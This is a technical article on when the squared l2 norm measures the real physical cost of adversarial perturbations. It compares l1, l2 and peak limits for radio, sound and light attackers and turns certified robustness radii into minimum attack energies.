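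All the attackers in the test made the drone fail every time. A learned attacker needed 0.65 seconds of jamming on average, compared with 0.92 for regular bursts and 1.83 for a greedy strategy. Assuming equal power, it used 29% less energy than the regular bursts. But regular bursts needed less time than the learned attacker against some other controllers whose sampling happened to line up with the bursts. The jammer's electricity use does not depend on the size of the resulting error in the motor commands, so a norm of that error would not measure the attacker's energy.

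## When the l2 norm is an adequate proxy

Attackers who send radio waves, play sounds or drive electric motors use energy in proportion to the square of a voltage, pressure or current. Their physical cost can therefore be proportional to the squared l2 norm, $C(\delta)=a\|\delta\|_2^2$. This formula does not apply to attackers who light a road sign or break into meters.

Up to a constant factor, the squared l2 norm is the only continuous cost that adds up over the coordinates and stays the same when the coordinate axes rotate. Suppose $C(\delta)=\sum_i c(\delta_i)$, with c continuous and c(0) = 0. A rotation can turn the pair (s, t) into $(\sqrt{s^2+t^2},\,0)$, so $c(s)+c(t)=c(\sqrt{s^2+t^2})$. If we write $c(s)=g(s^2)$, this becomes $g(u)+g(v)=g(u+v)$, where $u=s^2$ and $v=t^2$. The only continuous functions with this property are g(u) = au, so the cost must be $a\|\delta\|_2^2$.

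Radio energy behaves this way. The energies of successive samples add up, and by Parseval's theorem the total is the same whether it is computed from time samples or frequency components. The number of falsified meters also adds up, but a rotation can change it, because mixing two readings can turn one altered meter into two.

### Seven conditions

The squared l2 norm equals the attacker's cost, up to a constant, if all seven conditions in this table hold.

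| Condition | A case that breaks it | What to use instead |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers are an amplitude quantity, such as voltage, in a fixed load | Light reaching a camera pixel, which is already proportional to power | The l1 norm, plus any base illumination |
| The coordinates are the emitted samples or a unitary transform of them | A spectrogram in decibels | The energy of the emitted waveform |
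| Every coordinate has the same price | A loudspeaker that is less efficient at low frequencies | A weighted l2 norm |
| The sample spacing is fixed | Two recordings with different sampling rates | The squared l2 norm times the spacing |
| The attacker's source is separate from the legitimate one | A transmitter that alters its own signal | The change in total energy, cross term included |
| No peak limit or fixed cost matters more than energy | A short pulse that exceeds an amplifier's limit, or a laser device costing $1,000 | The l-infinity norm as well, or the price of the equipment |
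| Energy is the resource the attacker is short of | Electricity meters, or a thruster with little gas | A weighted count of meters, or the l1 norm for gas |

A changed sample spacing needs only a new constant, and unequal prices need only weights. Light, meters and propellant need a different function.

A study can use radio signals and still break several conditions. For example, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes perturbed rescaled Wi-Fi channel estimates, which break the condition that equal-sized changes require equal energy. Their models also use only the strength of each frequency, not its phase, so many different waveforms produce the same input. The attacker needs only the energy of the waveform that requires the least.

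### Unequal prices and the eigenvalue bound

Suppose the attacker emits a list of voltages e and the channel delivers δ = He, where H is an invertible matrix. Up to a constant, the emitted energy is

$$\|e\|_2^2=\delta^{T}W\delta,\qquad W=(HH^{T})^{-1}.$$

The plain l2 norm of δ ignores W, but the eigenvalues of W limit the resulting error. Because W is symmetric, it can be written as $Q\Lambda Q^{T}$, where Q is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and Λ is a diagonal matrix of the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, all positive. Let $z=Q^{T}\delta$, which has the same l2 norm as δ. Then $\delta^{T}W\delta=\sum_i\lambda_i z_i^2$. Replacing every eigenvalue by the smallest one, and then by the largest, gives

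$$\lambda_{\min}\|\delta\|_2^2\;\le\;\delta^{T}W\delta\;\le\;\lambda_{\max}\|\delta\|_2^2 .$$

Perturbations along the corresponding eigenvectors reach these limits, so the l2 norm alone cannot give tighter bounds. Two perturbations with the same l2 norm can differ in cost by up to $10\log_{10}(\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min})$ decibels. Setting the constant $a$ to $\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}\lambda_{\max}}$ limits the error of any estimate to half that many decibels in either direction.

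For example, suppose every sample arrives with an echo of half its amplitude, one sample later. A slowly changing wave and its echo reinforce each other, giving an amplitude gain of 1.5. A wave that changes sign at every sample partly cancels its own echo, giving a gain of 0.5. Treating the 256 samples as a repeating signal, the eigenvalues run from 1/1.5² = 0.44 to 1/0.5² = 4. The ratio is 9, or 9.5 dB. These are the costs of delivering the two standard perturbations, each with a squared l2 norm of 2.56:

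| Received perturbation | Emitted energy |
|---|---|
| Spread, all changes positive | 1.1 |
| Concentrated | 3.4 |
| Spread, signs alternating | 10.2 |

The best constant here is 1.33, which predicts 3.4 for all three perturbations. That is correct for the concentrated perturbation, whose energy is equal at all frequencies, but off by 4.8 dB for the other two.

Few perturbations have all their energy at the frequency with the lowest or highest weight, so the typical error may be smaller. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, examined two standard attacks on modulation classifiers. The legitimate signals had most of their energy in the lowest 15 of 128 frequency components, while the attacks' energy was widely spread. The physical cost of such an attack would be close to the average of the weights. However, an attacker who knows the channel has a reason to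 concentrate energy on the frequencies with low weights.

### When the cost follows the l1 norm

With light or propellant, the error depends on how evenly the attacker spreads the change. A useful measure is

$$S=\frac{\|\delta\|_1^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2},\qquad 1\le S\le N,$$

which equals k when k coordinates change by the same amount. The limits follow from the inequality between the two norms. Since $\|\delta\|_1=\sqrt{S}\,\|\delta\|_2$, any two perturbations a and b satisfy

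$$\frac{\|a\|_1}{\|b\|_1}=\sqrt{\frac{S_a}{S_b}}\;\frac{\|a\|_2}{\|b\|_2}.$$

If the two perturbations are about equally spread, the square root is close to 1 and the l2 norm ranks them correctly. It ranks them in the wrong order when the one with the smaller l2 norm is sufficiently more spread out. For example, halving the spread perturbation to 0.05 per coordinate gives it an l2 norm of 0.8 and an l1 norm of 12.8. The concentrated perturbation, left at full size, has an l2 norm and an l1 norm of 1.6. Its l2 norm is twice that of the halved spread perturbation, but it takes only an eighth as much light.

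Such differences also occur between successful attacks on the same picture. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) compared attacks with and without a limit on the change to any one colour value, matching their l1 norms to within 0.25%. On ImageNet, the median S was 215 without the limit and 1,770 with it.

Those medians imply that, for the same l1 norm, a typical unlimited perturbation had an l2 norm about 2.9 times as large as a typical limited one's. If pixel values were proportional to light, doubling the limited perturbation would double the light needed to project it, but its l2 norm would still be about 30% smaller than the unlimited one's.

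The choice of norm also determines which perturbation a researcher finds. In *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) approximated a classifier by a linear function and worked out the smallest change that could flip its label. If L is the lead of the correct label over its closest rival and g is the gradient of that lead, the smallest l_p norm of such a change is $L/\|g\|_q$, where q = p/(p − 1).

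Suppose the gradient has magnitudes (4, 2, 2, 1) and the attacker has to overcome a lead of 100. Ignoring signs, the smallest perturbation under each norm is:

| Norm minimised | Perturbation | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | (25, 0, 0, 0) | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| l2 | (16, 8, 8, 4) | 36 | 20 | 16 |
| l-infinity | (11.1, 11.1, 11.1, 11.1) | 44.4 | 22.2 | 11.1 |

If the attacker's cost is proportional to the l1 norm, minimising the l2 norm will overstate the minimum attack cost by 44%. Minimising the attacker's own cost function avoids this error. For a weighted cost $\delta^{T}W\delta$, the minimum-cost perturbation is proportional to $W^{-1}g$ and has cost $L^2/(g^{T}W^{-1}g)$.

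### Finer sampling, same energy

Sampling a waveform more finely raises its l2 norm without changing what the attacker emits. For samples T seconds apart, and fine enough to capture the waveform,

$$\|\delta\|_2^2\approx\frac{1}{T}\int\delta(t)^2\,dt .$$

The integral determines the energy and does not depend on the sampling interval T, so a fixed l2 budget allows less energy at higher sampling rates. With a resistance of 50 ohms, a budget of 1.6 volts allows 51 nanojoules when samples are a microsecond apart, but only 13 when they are a quarter of a microsecond apart.

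The energy of the concentrated perturbation after such a change depends on whether the researcher keeps its duration or its length in samples. If it is a pulse lasting a microsecond, sampling four times as often gives about four samples of 1.6 volts and the energy is unchanged. If it stays one sample long, the pulse lasts a quarter as long and takes a quarter of the energy.

*StablePDENet* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a paper on neural networks that solve differential equations, divides the squared norm by the number of measurement points so that larger sets of points do not automatically get more weight. This mean square is proportional to average power. A one-second signal uses 1,000 times as much energy as a one-millisecond signal with the same mean square, so a researcher interested in battery life has to multiply the mean square by the duration.

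Huang and colleagues also describe some perturbations as sums of a fixed set of smooth waves, and limit the l2 norm of the coefficients. If the waves are orthonormal, that norm equals the l2 norm of the continuous waveform, so it doesn't depend on the grid. This suits a transmitter with limited bandwidth, which cannot produce finer waves.

### Three uses of a cost measure

Stating a perturbation's energy in joules takes the most information. The researcher needs the sample spacing, the resistance of the load, the scale of the recorded numbers and the gain of the channel, and an error in any of them changes the answer. The eigenvalue bound then gives the uncertainty that remains because perturbations with the same l2 norm can require different amounts of energy.

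Ranking attacks by physical cost requires less information than computing the cost itself, because constant factors common to the attacks cancel. One attack is certain to have a higher physical cost than another if its l2 norm is more than $\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}}$ times as large. For the channel with an echo, this threshold is 3.

Researchers often compare attacks by their success under a common budget. This is fair only if attacks with the same budget have the same cost. *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (2021) tests how often perturbations designed on one image classifier fool others, with all perturbations kept within an l-infinity bound of 16 grey levels. Projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps, produced a root-mean-square change of about 7 levels. Versions with momentum produced about 12, and a one-step attack that pushes nearly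 every pixel to the limit can reach 16. If these changes were voltages, their energies would be in the ratio 1 : 2.9 : 5.2.

The larger perturbations usually transferred better. When the researchers stopped all the attacks at a root-mean-square change of 15, almost all of the seven optimisation methods had nearly the same success. Much of the apparent advantage of some methods had come from using more of the budget. The paper recommends reporting both norms.

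A guaranteed minimum cost can be far below the true cost, as long as it never exceeds it, so several of the seven conditions matter less. Amplifier losses, peak limits and equipment prices can only add to the cost of the emitted energy, so a minimum that ignores them still holds. The minimum can fail if the attacker alters a legitimate transmitter's own signal, because that change may save energy.

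### From a certified radius to a minimum energy

A certified l2 radius r is a proof that a classifier's answer for a given input stays the same for every perturbation with a norm below r. The most widely used method, randomised smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the most common label. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, and the two most common labels have probabilities $p_a$ and $p_b$, then

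$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_a)-\Phi^{-1}(p_b)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, r is 0.64.

Kim and colleagues proposed this defence for the modulation classifiers they had attacked over simulated radio channels. They note that received signals already contain noise, so smoothing raises the noise level only slightly. But the natural noise cannot replace the added noise, because each received window contains only one sample of it and the method needs many.

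The certificate applies at the classifier's input, so turning it into a cost means working back to the transmitter. Let $s_{\max}$ be the channel's largest amplitude gain, so that $\|He\|_2\le s_{\max}\|e\|_2$. If one unit at the classifier's input corresponds to u volts at the receiver, an attack can succeed only if $\|He\|_2\ge ur$. The transmitted energy must therefore satisfy

$$E\;\ge\;\frac{T}{R}\,\frac{(ur)^2}{s_{\max}^2}.$$

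Zhang and colleagues prove the same step for a filter placed in front of a smoothed radio classifier. If the filter magnifies the difference between any two signals by at most a factor of L, the certified radius before the filter is the radius after it divided by L. The same argument applies to a channel whose largest gain is known, with that gain as L.

Suppose a classifier takes 256 real samples a microsecond apart and has a certified radius of 0.5. One unit of sample amplitude is 10 microvolts across 50 ohms, and the channel reduces amplitude at least 1,000-fold. To change the classifier's output, the attacker must transmit at least 0.5 picojoules, an average of 2 nanowatts over the window. A 200-milliwatt transmitter has 100 million times that power. If the legitimate signal has a root-mean-square level of one unit, the radius corresponds to a PSR of −30 dB, far below the −10 dB at which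 Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation halved accuracy.

The attacker's position can matter more than the radius. Doubling the radius quadruples the minimum energy of an attack, but in open air, an attacker who moves to a tenth of the distance from the receiver needs only a hundredth of the energy. A guarantee must therefore assume that the attacker is as close as a fence or building allows. The guarantee also requires a fixed scale u. A receiver that adjusts its amplification to each signal changes u, and the attacker's own transmission can influence the adjustment.

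To mislead a classifier on ten separate windows, the attacker must supply the minimum energy ten times. If the windows overlap, one burst may affect several of them, so adding up the minimums would overstate the guarantee.

### What current certificates reach

The best-developed certificates are for photographs. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) used a generative image model to remove the smoothing noise before classification, and trained the classifier on the cases where the denoising worked worst. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used no random noise. Its networks, which have up to 2 billion parameters, are built so that the output never changes by more than the input in the l2 norm. The winning label's lead therefore gives a certified radius directly, without sampling error.

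These are the shares of ImageNet photographs that each method classified correctly and certified:

| l2 radius | Hedayatnia and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (36/255) | not reported | 41.2% |
| 0.5 | 74% | not reported |
| 1 | 64% | 22.4% |
| 2 | 40% | not reported |
| 3 | 29% | not reported |

The smoothing results come from only 100 photographs, so sampling alone gives them a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Certifying each photograph took 10,000 noisy copies, and the number of copies limits the certified radius. At a 0.1% risk of error, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of no more than about 3.2σ. A larger radius requires more copies or stronger noise, and stronger noise makes the photograph harder to classify.

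A perturbation with an l2 norm of 3, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, changes each value by about two grey levels out of 255. None of these radii is an energy, because pixel values represent light intensity.

Certificates for radio sensing are much less developed. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes also smoothed their activity-recognition models. On one dataset they report a certified accuracy of 82% and a mean radius of 0.59, but an accuracy of only 29% under attack. The two results are compatible because the attack's budget, a PSR of −10 dB, was probably far larger than the radius. If the radius is in the same rescaled units as the 85,500 numbers in each input, it corresponds to a PSR of about −54 dB. Neither figure gives a minimum transmitted energy unless one undoes the rescaling.

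When the cost follows the l1 norm, an l2 certificate still gives a valid lower bound on the cost. The l1 norm is never smaller than the l2 norm, so a certificate with an l2 radius of r also covers every perturbation with an l1 norm below r. A certificate designed for l1 can be stronger. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, an earlier method using uniform noise certified 69.8% at an l1 radius of 0.5, 59.4% at 1 and 29.2% at 3. Hedayatnia and colleagues' l2 certificates covered 62.8% at 0.5 and 46.6% at 1. The methods use different training, so the gap is only a rough guide to the benefit of choosing the right norm.

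An l2 certificate protects much less against l-infinity attacks with the same numerical budget. A change of ε in each of N coordinates has an l2 norm of $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$, so a radius of r covers l-infinity changes only up to $r/\sqrt{N}$. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares l2 certificates with l-infinity attacks of the same numerical size. Among inputs classified correctly without an attack, the share that withstood the attack exceeded the certified accuracy in every case, by up to 30 percentage points. The two figures have different denominators, though, because certified accuracy is a share of all inputs. The paper treats the comparison as a consistency check because the certificate does not cover all the attacks.

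### Limiting the total and the peak together

Since no single norm fits every device, one alternative is to limit the l1 norm and the largest change at the same time. Optical transmitters and thrusters already have two limits of this kind, on average and peak light or on propellant and maximum thrust. Shirian and colleagues tested such a pair on image files, using the set

$$\|\delta\|_1\le B,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le c .$$

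They ran three l1 attacks on each of six ordinary classifiers and lowered the cap c from 1 (no restriction) to 2/255. In all 18 combinations, some cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success. At the strictest cap that did so, the median attack kept 97% of its success, while its peak fell by 80% and S nearly tripled. For one ImageNet classifier, a cap of 4/255 lowered success only from 89% to 85%.

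If pixel values were proportional to light, an attacker could use a much dimmer lamp under the same limit on total light. A peak limit would then do little to protect ordinary classifiers.

This works only if the attacker designs the perturbation within both limits. On CIFAR-10, one attack succeeded 92% of the time when it stayed within a cap of 16/255 throughout the search. Cutting off the peaks of a finished perturbation reduced the success rate to 4%.

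Classifiers trained to resist attacks gave less consistent results. For one trained against l-infinity perturbations, the strongest l1 attack tested fell below 95% of its original success under every cap. Imperfect searches also distort the comparison. On another ImageNet classifier, an attack succeeded 63.5% of the time without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed some successful perturbations.

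Limiting the l1 norm to B and the l∞ norm to c also bounds the l2 norm, because $\|\delta\|_2^2\le\|\delta\|_1\|\delta\|_\infty\le Bc$. With B = 20, a cap of c = 4/255 lowers the largest possible l2 norm from 4.5 to 0.56. A photograph with a certified l2 radius of 1 would therefore be safe from every attack within both limits.

Combining a certificate with a peak limit also gives a much higher minimum for the total. An attack must have an l2 norm of at least r, so

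$$\|\delta\|_1\ge\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{\|\delta\|_\infty}\ge\frac{r^2}{c}.$$

If the certified l2 radius is 1 and the lamp can change each value by at most 4/255, the attacker needs at least about 64 units of light. Without that limit, the certificate guarantees only that the attacker needs at least 1 unit.

For radio and sound, a pair of limits on the l1 norm and the peak is a poor replacement for the l2 norm. Setting both limits to 1.6 (B = c = 1.6) allows the concentrated perturbation but excludes the spread one, whose l1 norm is 25.6, although both take the same energy. A radio attacker with a battery and an amplifier faces limits on energy and peak power, which correspond to the l2 and l-infinity norms. The l1 and peak limits also don't account for unequal prices, sampling rates or the number of meters behind the readings.

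### Choosing a measure

1. Identify the device that produces the perturbation and the resource that would stop the attacker first. It may be energy, peak power, propellant, material, access or money for equipment.
2. Convert the perturbation into the quantity that the device emits, undoing the receiver's scaling and the channel's losses. If the attacker edits stored data or readings, skip this step and count the places that require separate access.
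3. Write down the cost of that emission. A sum of squares calls for the l2 norm, a sum of absolute values for the l1 norm, and a count for the l0 distance.
4. If the squares have unequal weights, calculate $10\log_{10}(\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min})$. The loudspeaker with weights of 2,000 at 100 Hz and 400 at 1,000 Hz gives 7 dB. The plain l2 norm can then rank two mixtures of those tones correctly if their received energies are 10 dB apart, but may fail if they are 3 dB apart.
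5. Report the l-infinity norm as well if the device has a peak limit. If equipment is the main expense, report its price and the largest perturbation it can produce.
6. For a guarantee, use the lowest cost that the norm allows, with the attacker at the closest possible position and the channel at its strongest.
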